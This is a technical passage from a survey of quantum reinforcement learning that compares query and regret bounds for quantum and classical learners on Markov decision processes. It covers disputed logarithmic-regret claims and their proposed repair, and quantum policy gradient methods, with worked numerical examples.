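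This comparison assumes that ε is at most 1/√Γ. For larger ε, the first algorithm still needs SAΓ² queries, and the threshold falls to A = Γ/ε². With Γ = 100 and ε = 1, the newer algorithm needs fewer queries when there are more than 100 actions.

### The objection to superposed estimates

Dürr and Høyer's maximum-finding algorithm can fail on estimates in superposition. Doriguello objects that both Wang and colleagues and *Quantum Algorithms for Finite-horizon Markov Decision Processes* apply the algorithm to such estimates.

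The gap is in the proof that the search succeeds. Wang and colleagues argue that their mean estimation is almost identical to an ideal operation that writes one fixed, accurate number next to each action, because an inaccurate estimate is very unlikely. But amplitude estimation returns a value from a grid. If the true angle lies halfway between two grid points, the two are equally likely, and taking the median of more repetitions does not change that. Even when both values are accurate enough, the operation is far from any operation that writes a single number.

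Doriguello repairs the argument in two steps. The first is to use the more general routine of van Apeldoorn and others. This routine may return a slightly worse action, but only one whose estimate is at least the lowest acceptable estimate for the best action. Since the estimates are never too high, the policy's true value is at least the chosen estimate.

The second step deals with estimates outside the acceptable range. Doriguello's ideal operation may write any superposition of acceptable numbers, so the real operation differs from it only by also writing unacceptable ones. If these have probability at most δ₂, the two operations are at most √(2δ₂) apart, and the total distance over many uses is at most the sum of the distances for each use. Doriguello takes this argument from Chen and de Wolf. For a search with 1,000 uses, δ₂ = 5 × 10⁻¹¹ keeps the total distance to at most 0.01. The number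 of repetitions needed for each estimate grows only with the natural logarithm of 1/δ₂, which is about 24 in this example.

The objection affects the counts S√AΓ³/ε and S√AH³/ε. It doesn't affect the algorithms that estimate every action, since they measure all the estimates first and then compare ordinary numbers. The older search-based algorithms use the maximum finder in the same way as Doriguello's, so the same repair should work for them, with extra logarithmic factors in the counts.

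### Lower bounds for one coin

Wang and colleagues prove their lower bounds with the two-state MDP from the classical argument, in which learning the first state's value amounts to learning a coin's bias. They show that a fast learner could also solve a counting problem whose difficulty is known.

In approximate counting, the task is to decide whether a hidden string of n bits contains k ones or (1+η)k ones. The string can supply the randomness of the MDP. To draw a next state, the simulator picks a random position and reads the bit there. If the bit is 1, the process moves to the state without rewards. The quantum version reads a superposition of all positions and leaves the position in the leftover register, which gives a valid transition oracle that uses one read per query. A learner that finds the value with few queries therefore solves the counting problem with few reads.

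Nayak and Wu proved in 1999 that approximate counting takes on the order of (1/η)√(n/k) quantum reads. A classical algorithm needs about n/(η²k). In the hard MDP, the process falls with probability about 1/Γ, so n/k is about Γ. Fall probabilities that differ by about 8ε/Γ² give values that differ by 2ε, so η is about 8ε/Γ. Substituting these gives lower bounds of order Γ^1.5/ε for quantum learners and Γ³/ε² for classical ones.

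For the two coins that come up "stay" with probabilities 0.990 and 0.991, the rotations that prepare them differ by 0.295°. Each use of the rotation or its inverse can increase the angle between the learner's two possible states by at most 0.295°, whatever else the learner does. Telling the coins apart with 95% confidence requires an angle of at least 64°, so the learner needs at least 218 uses, compared with a classical minimum of 26,000 flips.

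### Lower bounds for many actions and states

Now the first state has A actions, each with its own coin, and every coin has one of the two biases. The lower bound depends on what the learner has to output:

- To find v∗, the learner has to decide whether at least one coin is better. This is the logical OR of A counting problems. A theorem by Reichardt shows that a quantum algorithm for the OR of A independent problems needs at least on the order of √A times as many queries as for one problem. For classical algorithms, the factor is A.
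- To find a near-optimal policy, it has to identify the better coin when there is exactly one. Wang and colleagues obtain the same bound for this task.
- To find q∗, it has to classify all A coins. These are A separate answers, and the quantum cost also rises by a factor of A.

As in the classical proof, placing S/2 copies of this MDP side by side extends the bounds to many states. Reichardt's results show that the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of copies, so the bounds become S√AΓ^1.5/ε for v∗ and for policies, and SAΓ^1.5/ε for q∗.

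Quantum search saves queries when the learner wants one item from a long list, such as the best of A actions. There is no speedup in S because a policy has to give a good action in every state, and in the hard environments solving one copy doesn't help to solve the others. Wang and colleagues leave open whether greater speedups are possible when the learner needs only a few entries of the policy or the value function, or when the environment has special structure.

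*Quantum Algorithms for Finite-horizon Markov Decision Processes* derives its lower bounds from those for discounted problems. If a discounted task is cut off after about Γ · log(1/ε) steps, the remaining rewards add little to the total. A learner for finite tasks could therefore solve the discounted problem to within 2ε. The resulting lower bounds are S√AH^1.5/ε for policies and SAH^1.5/ε for q∗, each divided by a power of log(1/ε).

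### How far apart the bounds are

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The upper bound SAΓ^1.5/ε holds only when ε is at most about 1/√Γ, and *Quantum Algorithms for Finite-horizon Markov Decision Processes* proves the quantum lower bounds for H-step tasks only for ε below ½.

| What the learner has to find | Classical draws | Quantum queries that suffice | Quantum queries that some environments require |
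|---|---|---|---|
| q∗, discounted | SAΓ³/ε² | SAΓ^1.5/ε | SAΓ^1.5/ε |
| Policy, discounted | SAΓ³/ε² | the smaller of SAΓ^1.5/ε and S√AΓ^2.5/ε | S√AΓ^1.5/ε |
| Policy, H steps, same transitions at every step | SAH³/ε² | S√AH^2.5/ε | S√AH^1.5/ε |
| Policy, H steps, step-dependent transitions | SAH⁴/ε² | S√AH^2.5/ε | S√AH^1.5/ε |
| Policy, average reward | SAB/ε² | S√AB/ε, for span contractions | – |

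In the example with S = A = 100, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the three algorithms for discounted problems need about 10⁸, 10¹⁰ and 10⁹ queries, and the lower bound for learning a policy is 10⁷.

Logarithmic factors change this ranking. With a failure probability of 1%, the logarithmic factors in the published bounds multiply the counts by about 42,000 for the first algorithm, 900 for the second and 1,800 for Doriguello's. If all unspecified constants are 1, the bounds become roughly 8 × 10¹², 9 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹², so Doriguello's algorithm, the newest, has the lowest. The first algorithm's factor is large partly because it uses a mean estimation routine that later ones improve on.

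All three figures are far above 1.7 × 10⁸, the classical lower bound given earlier for the hardest environments of this size, which applies to learners that fix their draws in advance. The theorems therefore do not establish a quantum advantage for this example, but they do establish that the classical requirement grows faster as ε shrinks. With the same assumptions about constants, Doriguello's bound falls below the classical lower bound once ε shrinks to about four millionths.

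The first algorithm of Wang and colleagues is optimal for q∗ up to logarithmic factors when ε is small. For policies, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √A or Γ, whichever is smaller, which is 10 in the example. The bounds agree if either A or Γ stays constant while everything else grows.

For tasks with H steps, the gap is a factor of H. A stronger lower bound might narrow it when transitions depend on the step, because the current bound comes from environments with the same transitions at every step. Step-dependent transitions raise the classical sample count by a factor of H. If they raised the quantum lower bound by the same factor, it would match Doriguello's algorithm, but none of these papers proves that they do.

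To close the gap for the discounted problem by lowering the upper bound, a learner would have to search among the actions without repeating its main estimate in every round. Wang and colleagues suggest varying the number and length of the epochs to get an algorithm between their two. They also connect the problem to the question of whether a classical learner can learn from SAΓ³/ε² draws while storing only about S numbers instead of SA. Such a learner would not need a table with an entry for every action, which is what prevents the use of maximum finding.

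Another approach would be to make the model-based method quantum, since its classical version is optimal for every ε. The direct way is to estimate each pair's next-state probabilities with a quantum algorithm. If the estimates for each pair have a total absolute error of η, the values can be wrong by about ηΓ², so the learner needs η = ε/Γ². Learning S probabilities this accurately takes about SΓ²/ε queries per pair, or S²AΓ²/ε in total. In the example that is 10¹¹ queries, more than any of the three algorithms above uses. The classical model-based learner avoids the extra factor of S because it only needs accurate averages of the values. Wang and colleagues list finding a quantum counterpart of that argument as an open problem.

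## Claims of logarithmic regret for quantum learners

In the worst case, a classical learner's regret grows at least like √K over K episodes. Several papers since 2022 claim that a quantum learner's regret grows like log K or a small power of log K. Over a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and ln K is about 14. The claim is proven for multi-armed bandits, with matching upper and lower bounds. For MDPs, the published algorithms are in dispute, and the proposed repair lets the learner make queries that don't count toward its regret.

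The claims all derive logarithmic regret from exploration bonuses that shrink faster. A classical learner's bonuses shrink only like 1/√i after i visits, so its regret grows like √K. With quantum mean estimation they can shrink like 1/i, and their sum over n visits then grows like 1 + ½ + … + 1/n, which is only about ln n. A quadratic saving in samples thus becomes an exponential saving in regret, provided that the learner can run quantum mean estimation while it acts.

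### Bandits, where the learner can stay on one arm

Wan, Zhang and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind in *Quantum Multi-Armed Bandits and Stochastic Linear Bandits Enjoy Logarithmic Regrets*. In each of T rounds, their learner chooses one of A arms and uses that arm's reward oracle, or its inverse, at most once. The round's regret is the gap between the best arm's mean reward and the chosen arm's. The learner is not allowed to put arms into superposition, because it would then explore all of them in a single round. Each round therefore has a definite regret, even though the learner measures no reward in most rounds.

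The algorithm keeps an estimate and an error margin r for every arm. After a first short look at each arm, it works in stages:

1. The learner picks the arm whose estimate plus margin is highest.
2. It halves that arm's margin r.
3. It stays on the arm for (c/r) · ln(1/δ) consecutive rounds, where c is a constant, and uses them all for one quantum mean estimation.
4. It measures the result and updates the estimate.

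The learner cannot switch arms in the middle of a stage, because the estimation reveals nothing before its final measurement.

If all estimates are within their margins, the learner picks an arm with gap Δ only while the arm's margin is at least Δ/2. A stage with margin r lasts about 1/r rounds, and the learner loses at most about r in each, so the loss in that stage is bounded by a constant. The arm's earlier stages were shorter, so the total loss on the arm is at most 8c · ln(1/δ), whatever its gap. With a gap of 0.01, for example, the last stage has a margin of 1/256, and the stages take 511c · ln(1/δ) rounds in total, with a loss of about 5c · ln(1/δ). A classical learner needs about 1/r² rounds to reach a margin of r, so its loss in a stage can be about 1/r, which grows as the gap shrinks.

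Setting δ = 1/T gives a regret of about A ln T, but the constants delay the advantage. For 100 arms, if the unspecified constants are 1, the bound falls below the classical √(AT) after about 1.3 million rounds.

Wan and colleagues asked whether the regret has to grow with T. Liu, Li and Lui (2026) proved in *Quantum Multi-Armed Bandits and Linear Bandits* that it does. The best possible worst-case regret is a constant times A · log(1 + T/A), and a refined analysis shows that the same algorithm attains it.

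The usual classical argument for a log T term relies on the fact that classical flips never distinguish two coins with certainty, so a smaller error always takes more flips. That argument does not work here, because two known quantum coins can be distinguished perfectly. For reward probabilities of 5/12 and 7/12, the arrows that represent the coins start 9.6° apart, and ten uses are enough to make them perpendicular, so one measurement distinguishes them without error.

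This works only if the learner knows where to stop, and no stopping point suits every case when the better arm's probability may lie anywhere between 7/12 and 2/3. Liu and colleagues show that, after q uses, the probability of declaring an arm inferior is a trigonometric polynomial in the arrow's angle, of degree at most 2q. This polynomial must be large at 5/12 and at most δ on the whole interval, which forces q to grow like log(1/δ). To keep regret low, the learner must keep its error to at most about A/T, ignoring logarithmic factors. It therefore needs on the order of log(T/A) uses of each inferior arm, and each use adds a fixed amount of regret.

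In a linear bandit, the mean reward of an action is a weighted sum of d known features. Wan and colleagues achieved regret of about d², up to powers of log T. Liu and colleagues reduced this to about d when the number of actions is polynomial in d, and proved a lower bound of order d · log(1 + T/d). For arbitrary sets of actions, the best possible power of d is still unknown.

All these bounds assume a noise-free quantum computer that controls the reward's randomness. Chen and Cai (2026) warn in *Towards Noise-Resilient Quantum Multi-Armed and Stochastic Linear Bandits* that hardware noise can bias the estimates and remove the speedup. They propose a Bayesian estimator that lowered regret in simulations with several kinds of noise.

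### The algorithm of Zhong and colleagues

A bandit learner can choose the same arm repeatedly, but in an MDP the environment moves to another state after every action, and the learner may not return to the previous state for a long time. Zhong and colleagues (ICML 2024) name this as the main difference from bandits. Their learner can use the transition oracle only at states it has reached, and only once per step of an episode.

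Their tabular algorithm, Quantum UCRL, groups the episodes into phases of H episodes each and keeps the policy fixed during a phase. Each episode of a phase serves one step h:

1. The learner plays the policy in superposition up to step h and measures the state. The outcome s has the same probability as in an ordinary episode. The policy then determines the action a.
2. The learner applies the transition oracle to s, a and a blank register, and stores the output without measuring it. It also stores the output of the inverse.
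3. It adds 1 to the count n for this combination of step, state and action.
4. When n reaches a power of two, it uses the states stored since the last estimate to estimate all the next-state probabilities. The measurement destroys those states, so the store starts again from empty.

At the end of the phase, the learner adds a bonus of about HS/n to each reward and plans backwards, as UCBVI does, to obtain the next policy.

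The fourth step uses doubling because a quantum learner consumes its states when it makes an estimate, whereas a classical learner can reuse old samples in every new one. With doubling, the estimate made at visit 1,024 uses the states from the preceding 512 visits and remains in use until visit 2,048. The current estimate is therefore always based on at least a constant fraction of the visits so far.

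If n stored states allowed an estimate with total absolute error of about S/n, the regret bound would follow. The i-th visit to a combination would add about HS/i, so all visits to it would add about HS · ln K. Over all SAH combinations, the total would be about S²AH² · ln K. Each phase uses only one episode for each step, which multiplies the bound by H. The theorem states a regret of S²AH³, times log K and another logarithmic factor. By the usual conversion, S²AH³/ε episodes would be enough to find an ε-optimal policy.

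For S = A = H = 100, the factor S²AH³ in the quantum bound is 10¹², while the classical rate √(SAH³K) is 10⁵ · √K. Even ignoring the logarithms, the quantum bound is lower only after 10¹⁴ episodes.

The same paper has a second algorithm for linear mixture MDPs, with a claimed regret of d^2.5 · H^4.5, times logarithmic factors. In each phase, the learner estimates the average features that the current policy encounters at each step and the average value of the next state, then fits the unknown weights by regression. If w is the uncertainty that remains in a phase, the phase takes about √d · H²/w episodes and loses at most about dH^1.5 · w in each. The w cancels, as the margin does in a bandit stage, so the regret is at most about d^1.5 · H^3.5 per phase. Multiplying by the roughly dH phases gives the claimed total.

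### Two papers by Ganguly and colleagues

*Quantum Computing Provides Exponential Regret Improvement in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Ganguly, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is concurrent work on tabular episodic reinforcement learning. Its learner plays classically and observes each next state, but also receives quantum states that encode the next-state probabilities. Its regret bound is about S²AH², a factor of H lower than that of Zhong and colleagues. They attribute the difference to the access model, since their own learner must use separate episodes for each step.

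*Quantum Speedups in Regret Analysis of Infinite Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Ganguly, Xu and Aggarwal, 2023) extended the idea to a single unbroken run judged by average reward. The learner receives one quantum state per step and measures the collected states only at the end of each epoch. It then merges the new estimate with the older ones, weighting each by its count. Ambainis and colleagues list the bound as BS⁵A⁴, where B is the bias span. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound does not grow with T, but it is 10¹⁸ for 100 states, 100 actions and B = 1. Since no learner can lose more than 1 per step, the bound does not improve on that trivial limit during the first 10¹⁸ steps.

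*A Survey on Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2022), whose later versions cover these papers, reports an exponential improvement over classical results.

### The objection to stored states

Ambainis and colleagues call the results of all three papers "wrong". Their argument has the following steps:

1. At every visit to a state-action pair, the learner uses the oracle once on a fresh register and stores the output. After n visits it has n separate states.
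2. When enough states have accumulated, the algorithm passes them to amplitude estimation or a related routine.
3. These routines instead have to apply the oracle and its inverse many times in succession to a single state.
4. A store of separate outputs therefore cannot replace the sequence of uses, so the claimed error of order 1/n does not follow.

For the two coins with "stay" probabilities of 0.990 and 0.991, one measurement after 105 successive uses identifies the coin correctly about 76% of the time. With 105 stored outputs, the best possible measurement is correct 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Stored outputs of the inverse carry no more information than those of the oracle. Reaching 76% takes about 11,600 stored states, roughly the square of 105. With only n stored states to measure, the error falls like 1/√n, and the regret argument gives √K again.

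The tabular proof of Zhong and colleagues has a gap in one inference. They correctly observe that the stored states are the same as n independent outputs of an oracle for that state-action pair, but they then apply a theorem that requires use of the oracle itself. In their average-reward paper, Ganguly and colleagues state explicitly that the learner gets one copy of the state at each step, so the same objection applies directly. Their episodic paper is harder to judge. It assumes that the environment can supply several copies of the next state, but its definitions also include the operation that prepares them. A learner that has this operation and its inverse can run the estimation, but the regret does not count the many queries this takes.

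Ambainis and colleagues consider the fault repairable, and they thank Yecheng Xue, a coauthor of the paper by Zhong and colleagues, for clarifications. In the repaired tabular algorithm, visits allow the learner to make queries but no longer supply data. For example, when the visit count for a state-action pair reaches 512, the learner pauses in that state and uses the oracle and its inverse about 512 times in succession, without incurring regret. The bound of S²AH³ then holds, but in a different model from the one Zhong and colleagues used.

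The objection cites only the tabular algorithm of Zhong and colleagues and does not directly apply to their algorithm for linear mixtures. The linear mixture algorithm stores no outputs. It builds a circuit that plays the policy from the fixed first state up to step h without measuring, and passes this circuit to the mean estimation routine. Since every episode starts in the same state, the learner can run the circuit and its inverse in succession, with each run counted as one episode. Every tabular MDP is also a linear mixture MDP with S²A features, so this approach would also give logarithmic regret for tabular tasks, though with much higher powers of S and A. This result depends on how reversed episodes are counted.

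A tabular learner might also avoid the store by keeping one unfinished estimation for each combination of step, state and action, and advancing it by one use of the oracle at every visit. The environment would then have to act on the unfinished estimation instead of a blank register, and sometimes run backwards. It is again unclear how much reward such an episode would earn.

### Regret for steps in superposition

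Ambainis and colleagues see two problems with the definition of regret itself. First, if the learner interacts with the environment in superposition, the rewards are in superposition too, and their total is not a definite number, especially when the learner applies further operations and measurements in between. Second, the inverse of a step has no classical counterpart, so it is unclear how to count it. Suppose the operator runs a machine hard, the machine breaks, and the operator applies the inverse so that it works again. A classical operator would have lost a step to the repair. One could say that the quantum operator has lost nothing, has given back the reward as well, or has used two steps.

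The bandit papers settle this by convention. Each use of an arm's oracle or its inverse adds that arm's gap to the regret. For each episode, Zhong and colleagues add the difference between the best policy's value and the value of the policy in use. Regret is well defined under both conventions because the learner never chooses the arm or policy in superposition.

However, regret under these conventions is a count of queries that gives more weight to those made to bad arms or under bad policies, not a measure of lost reward. In the tabular algorithm of Zhong and colleagues, the episode that serves step 1 needs only one transition, but its regret is calculated as if the learner had followed the policy to the end. A reversed episode earns no reward in the ordinary sense. The bandit theorems are correct about the weighted count, but they do not show that a quantum learner would collect more reward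 over T rounds.

### Acting and querying in turns

To avoid these problems, Ambainis and colleagues separate acting from quantum querying. In an online phase, the learner acts classically and accumulates regret as usual. In the offline phase that follows, it may apply the transition oracle and its inverse to any states without accumulating regret. After an online phase of τ steps, it may make at most about τ^β queries, where the exponent β is the budget. A classical learner in the same model gets the same number of ordinary draws from a simulator.

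In each offline phase, the learner uses its whole budget to compute the best policy it can with a simulator algorithm. It then follows this policy in the next online phase, which is longer than the previous one by a constant factor.

The average-reward task gives the simplest derivation of the regret, because ε is then the loss per step. Suppose that a quantum learner needs Q/ε queries for an ε-optimal policy and a classical one needs C/ε² draws. After t steps, the current policy comes from about t^β queries, up to a constant. Solving Q/ε = t^β and C/ε² = t^β for ε gives the loss in step t:

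- Q/t^β for the quantum learner
- √C/t^(β/2) for the classical learner.

The regret is the sum of these losses over all t up to T. The sum of 1/t^x grows like T^(1−x) if x is below 1, grows like ln T if x equals 1, and stays below a fixed limit if x is above 1. The exponent x is β for the quantum learner and β/2 for the classical learner, so the quantum sum becomes logarithmic at β = 1 and the classical sum at β = 2. The table shows the sums for a million steps, without the factors Q and √C.

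| Budget β | Free queries after 10⁶ steps | Classical growth | Classical sum | Quantum growth | Quantum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10³ | T^0.75 | 42,000 | √T | 2,000 |
| 1 | 10⁶ | √T | 2,000 | ln T | 14 |
| 1.5 | 10⁹ | T^0.25 | 123 | bounded | 2.6 |
| 2 | 10¹² | ln T | 14 | bounded | 1.6 |

A classical learner can achieve √T regret without any free draws, by exploring as it acts. A budget of ½ or less therefore gives the quantum learner no better growth than √T. Between ½ and 1, its regret grows as a smaller power of T. The quantum bound is logarithmic while the classical bound is a power of T only when the budget is at least 1 and less than 2. Near 2, this difference matters little in practice, because the classical bound grows so slowly. At β = 1.9, it grows like T^0.05, which only doubles over the first million steps.

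At β = 1, the simulator algorithms give the following bounds, omitting logarithmic factors. The third column gives the disputed bounds, which allow transitions to change from step to step in the episodic case.

| Task | Classical, β = 1 | Earlier quantum claims | Quantum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of H steps | √(SAHT) | S²AH³ (Zhong and colleagues), S²AH² (Ganguly and colleagues) | the smaller of SAH^1.5 and S√AH² |
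| Discounted | √(SAΓ³T) | – | the smaller of SAΓ^1.5 and S√AΓ³ |
| Average reward | √(SABT) | BS⁵A⁴ (Ganguly and colleagues) | S√AB, for span contractions |

For S = A = H = 100, the regret bounds claimed earlier for the episodic setting are 10¹² and 10¹⁰, and the new bound is 10⁷. Ignoring logarithms, the new bound falls below the classical one after about 10⁸ steps, or a million episodes. Using Doriguello's later simulator algorithm in the offline phases would reduce the new bound to S√A·H^1.5, or 10⁶.

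### Is this still learning by acting?

In this model, the learner computes every policy from the free queries and ignores the transitions it observes online. It also has no exploration problem, since it can prepare any state in an offline phase. On the 30-step combination lock, it can query the last position before it has found the way there. The repaired version of the algorithm by Zhong and colleagues is closer to ordinary live learning in this respect, because it queries the oracle only at the state where the last online phase ended.

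The result also depends on queries adding nothing to the regret. Suppose each query could add up to 1, as a step of bad behaviour would. A learner that first makes N queries and then follows the resulting policy could have a regret of N + QT/N. This is smallest when N = √(QT), where it equals 2√(QT), so the regret grows like √T again. Bandit learners avoid this because querying an arm adds only that arm's gap to the regret, and they make most of their queries on arms with small gaps.

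It is also unclear where a query limit of this kind would apply. A learner with the environment's source code can make all its queries before it takes any action, and nothing about the program ties the number of queries to the number of steps. Ambainis and colleagues say that without the limit the learner could make its regret as small as desired. They suggest the limit might apply to a quantum computer that, because of heavy traffic or cost, a learner can use freely only when the computer is idle.

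An advantage of the model is that it compares the two learners on equal terms. Both act classically and get the same number of free queries, and regret is defined in the usual way. At β = 1, the classical learner's regret still grows as √T despite the free queries, while the quantum learner's becomes logarithmic. This reflects the familiar difference between needing 1/ε² classical samples and 1/ε quantum queries to reach accuracy ε. A classical learner also gets logarithmic regret if its number of free queries is squared.

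No lower bound shows that these regret bounds are the best possible. Ambainis and colleagues list proving lower bounds as an open problem, along with finding a meaningful quantum model that has no offline phase and still allows logarithmic regret. The lower bound for bandits does not help, because it counts regret for every query. Zhong and colleagues deduce a lower bound of S√A·H^1.5 for their own setting from the number of queries needed with a simulator. But an episode contains H queries, so their argument supports a bound of only about S√(AH). This bound does not grow with the number of episodes, which leaves open whether a quantum learner's regret in an MDP has to grow at all.

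## Policy gradients, policy search and exponential speedups

The simulator algorithms compute a value for every state, so their query counts grow in proportion to S. Other quantum methods adjust a policy directly, or search through complete action sequences or policies, without computing a table of values. Their reported speedups range from a constant factor to exponential, but some are in the number of queries needed for one gradient, some are in the number of episodes before the first reward, and one separation is only in computing time.

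### An episode as one quantum computation

A policy gradient method describes a policy by d adjustable numbers, called weights. It estimates the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the expected total reward changes with each weight. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that raises this reward, and repeats. A neural network can represent a policy with far fewer weights than the environment has states.

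Suppose the machine runs for two steps without a discount and breaks with probability ½ when run hard. The policy has one weight x, the probability of running a working machine hard. The expected total reward is then (0.9 + 0.1x)(2 − x/2). At x = ½ its slope is −0.3, so the learner should lower x.

A learner that does not know this formula can estimate the slope from episodes. It scores each episode by adding up the derivatives of the chosen actions' log-probabilities. At x = ½, each hard run adds 2 to the score and each gentle run adds −2. By the policy gradient theorem, the slope is the average product of an episode's total reward and its score.

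| First action | Next state | Second action | Probability | Total reward | Score | Reward × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | working | gentle | 1/4 | 1.8 | −4 | −7.2 |
| gentle | working | hard | 1/4 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| hard | working | gentle | 1/8 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| hard | working | hard | 1/8 | 2.0 | 4 | 8 |
| hard | broken | repair | 1/4 | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |

The last column, weighted by the probabilities, averages −0.3.

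Jerbi, Cornelissen and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum policy gradient algorithms*, turn the whole episode into one reversible circuit:

1. The policy, itself written as a quantum circuit, produces a superposition of actions for the current state.
2. The transition oracle adds a superposition of next states.
3. The learner alternates these two operations H times, using fresh registers each time. This gives a superposition of all trajectories, in which each amplitude is the square root of the trajectory's probability.
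4. A further calculation looks up the rewards and writes the total reward times the score next to each trajectory.

The gradient is the average of the number in the last register, so the learner can apply quantum mean estimation to the complete circuit. In the example, this number has a standard deviation of 4.7, so estimating the slope to within 0.1 takes about 2,200 classical episodes, but about 47 uses of the circuit and its inverse, ignoring constants. The number of states does not appear in this count.

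### When the speedup is quadratic

With many weights, the learner has to estimate many averages at once, and quantum mean estimation can then lose part of its advantage. Jerbi and colleagues therefore state conditions on the policy. The analytical method described above needs a bound B on the size of a single step's contribution to the score. If B bounds the sum of the absolute values of the contribution's d entries, or its Euclidean length, the speedup is fully quadratic. If B bounds only the largest entry, the quantum count grows by a factor of √d.

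Their numerical method estimates slopes by comparing the values of policies with slightly different weights, without using scores. The quantum version prepares a superposition of many nearby settings of the weights, records each setting's value as a rotation of its amplitude, and reads off the slopes with a Fourier transform. This works only if the value changes smoothly with the weights. The smoothness constant D bounds how quickly the action probabilities and all their higher derivatives can change.

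The table gives the number of episodes needed to estimate every entry of the gradient to within ε. The example uses H = Γ = 100, ε = 0.1, d = 10,000, B = 2 and D = 1, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | Classical episodes | Quantum episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | (BHΓ/ε)² | BHΓ/ε | 4 × 10¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁵ |
| Numerical | d(DH²Γ/ε)² | √d · DH²Γ/ε | 10¹⁸ and 10⁹ |

The classical figures are for particular estimators that use the same smoothness conditions. Jerbi and colleagues leave open whether every classical method needs this many episodes. They also conjecture that a better analysis would remove one factor of H from the numerical method.

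They show that two kinds of parametrized quantum circuit meet the conditions. These circuits contain gates with adjustable settings, and their measurement outcomes determine the action. In the first kind, each outcome stands for an action, the weights are the gate settings, and D is at most 1. In the second, the gate settings are fixed, the learner trains only the weights that convert outcome probabilities into preferences for actions, and B is at most 2.

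This speedup requires coherent access to the environment but not a quantum policy, although Jerbi and colleagues present it as a benefit of using quantum policies in quantum-accessible environments. The bound on B holds for any inputs that are non-negative and sum to 1, as probabilities do, so a classical policy that applies the same formula to such inputs also has B ≤ 2 and gets the same speedup.

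### From a gradient to a good policy

Even with accurate gradients, gradient ascent generally leads to a stationary point, where no small change of the weights helps, though a much better policy may exist elsewhere. Ordinary gradient ascent needs on the order of 1/ε² updates to bring the gradient below ε. If each update takes 1/ε queries instead of 1/ε² episodes, the total falls from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³, which is less than a quadratic speedup.

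The gradient can also be too small to be useful. On the 30-step combination lock, a policy that acts at random opens the lock about once in a billion episodes. If the policy has a separate preference for each action at each position, every entry of the gradient is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in size. Even with an estimate accurate to 10⁻⁶, the learner can't distinguish these entries from zero, so it can't determine how to improve the policy.

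According to *A Survey on Quantum Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 master's thesis by Cornelissen combined a parametrized policy with a quantum gradient routine and concluded that the resulting optimisation algorithm does not necessarily give a speedup.

Xu and Aggarwal (2025), in *Accelerating Quantum Reinforcement Learning with a Quantum Natural Policy Gradient Based Approach*, prove a guarantee about the policies themselves. Their algorithm uses the natural gradient, which corrects for the fact that equal changes in different weights can change the policy by very different amounts. The correction requires the Fisher matrix, which contains the average product of each pair of entries in the single-step scores. The algorithm updates the policy in an outer loop and computes each update in an inner loop, using quantum mean estimation to estimate the ordinary gradient and the Fisher matrix.

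Classical versions end each sampled trajectory at a random time, which makes the estimates correct on average. A quantum circuit that holds trajectories of random length is hard to build, so Xu and Aggarwal cut every trajectory off after the same number of steps. This introduces a bias that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. For γ = 0.99 and 2,000 steps, their bound on the gradient error is about 0.0004 times the largest possible single-step score.

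To come within ε of its target, the algorithm makes about 1/ε policy updates. Random errors in the updates partly cancel, so their variance only needs to be near ε, or their standard deviation near √ε. Estimating each update that precisely takes about 1/√ε quantum queries, compared with 1/ε classical samples. Multiplying by the number of updates gives totals of about 1/ε^1.5 queries and 1/ε² samples, leaving out all other factors. For ε = 0.01, 100 updates take 10 queries each, or 1,000 in total, compared with 100 samples each, or 10,000 in total.

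Quantum mean estimation speeds up only the inner loop. Xu and Aggarwal cite Sidford and Zhang's work on convex optimisation, where a method of this form also reaches 1/ε^1.5. A different method does better there, but it relies on convexity, which roughly means that any local minimum is also a global one. Policy optimisation lacks this property. Quantum algorithms for small tables of states already achieve 1/ε, so the new rate matters mainly when a table would be too large.

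The theorem guarantees that the average value of all the policies produced along the way is at most √b + ε below the optimum, where b measures how poorly the chosen class of policies can represent the advantages of different actions. If b = 0.01, the guarantee allows a gap of 0.1 no matter how many queries the learner makes. The theorem also assumes that the scores are bounded and change smoothly, and that the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix stay above a fixed positive constant.

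These conditions are hard to meet together. Xu and Aggarwal note that b is zero for softmax policies, which turn a table of preferences into probabilities. But with two actions and one weight for their relative preference, the Fisher information in a state is π(1−π), where π is the probability of the first action. It falls from 0.25 at π = 0.5 to about 0.01 at π = 0.99, and approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic. Since the best policy in a finite MDP can be deterministic, no fixed positive lower limit on the Fisher information holds all the way to the optimum. Xu and Aggarwal instead give Gaussian policies for continuous actions as their example of a class with a well-behaved Fisher matrix.

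### Kernel policies and critics

*Quantum Policy Gradient in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (Bossens, Bharti and Thompson, 2024) changes the form of the policy. Its learner stores N representative states and an action for each. In a new state, it averages the stored actions, giving more weight to those whose states resemble the new one. The resemblance is measured by a function called a kernel, which a quantum circuit can compute. For actions with k numerical components, the policy has Nk weights, which may be far fewer than a comparable quantum circuit needs. One kernel parameter controls how widely the policy generalises from each stored state.

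With the methods of Jerbi and colleagues, these policies need about the same number of queries. Bossens and colleagues reduce the number further by adding a critic, a separate estimate of how much reward each action leads to. The range of the averaged quantity then depends on how far the critic's predictions are from a baseline, rather than on the largest possible total reward. If rewards are at most 1, episodes last 100 steps and the predictions stay within 5 of the baseline, the bound for one gradient falls by a factor of 20.

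This saving requires a useful critic, which the learner has to train. The theorems again cover only the estimation of a gradient. Bossens and colleagues trained one of their kernel policies in a numerical simulation, but with ordinary sampling. When they compared estimation errors, they calculated the quantum curve from the expected quadratic improvement instead of simulating the quantum algorithm.

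| What the method finds | Classical rate | Quantum rate |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient, to within ε (Jerbi and colleagues, Bossens and colleagues) | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| A point where the gradient is below ε, by plain gradient ascent | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε³ |
| Policies within √b + ε of the optimum on average (Xu and Aggarwal) | 1/ε² | 1/ε^1.5 |

### Searching for a rewarded sequence

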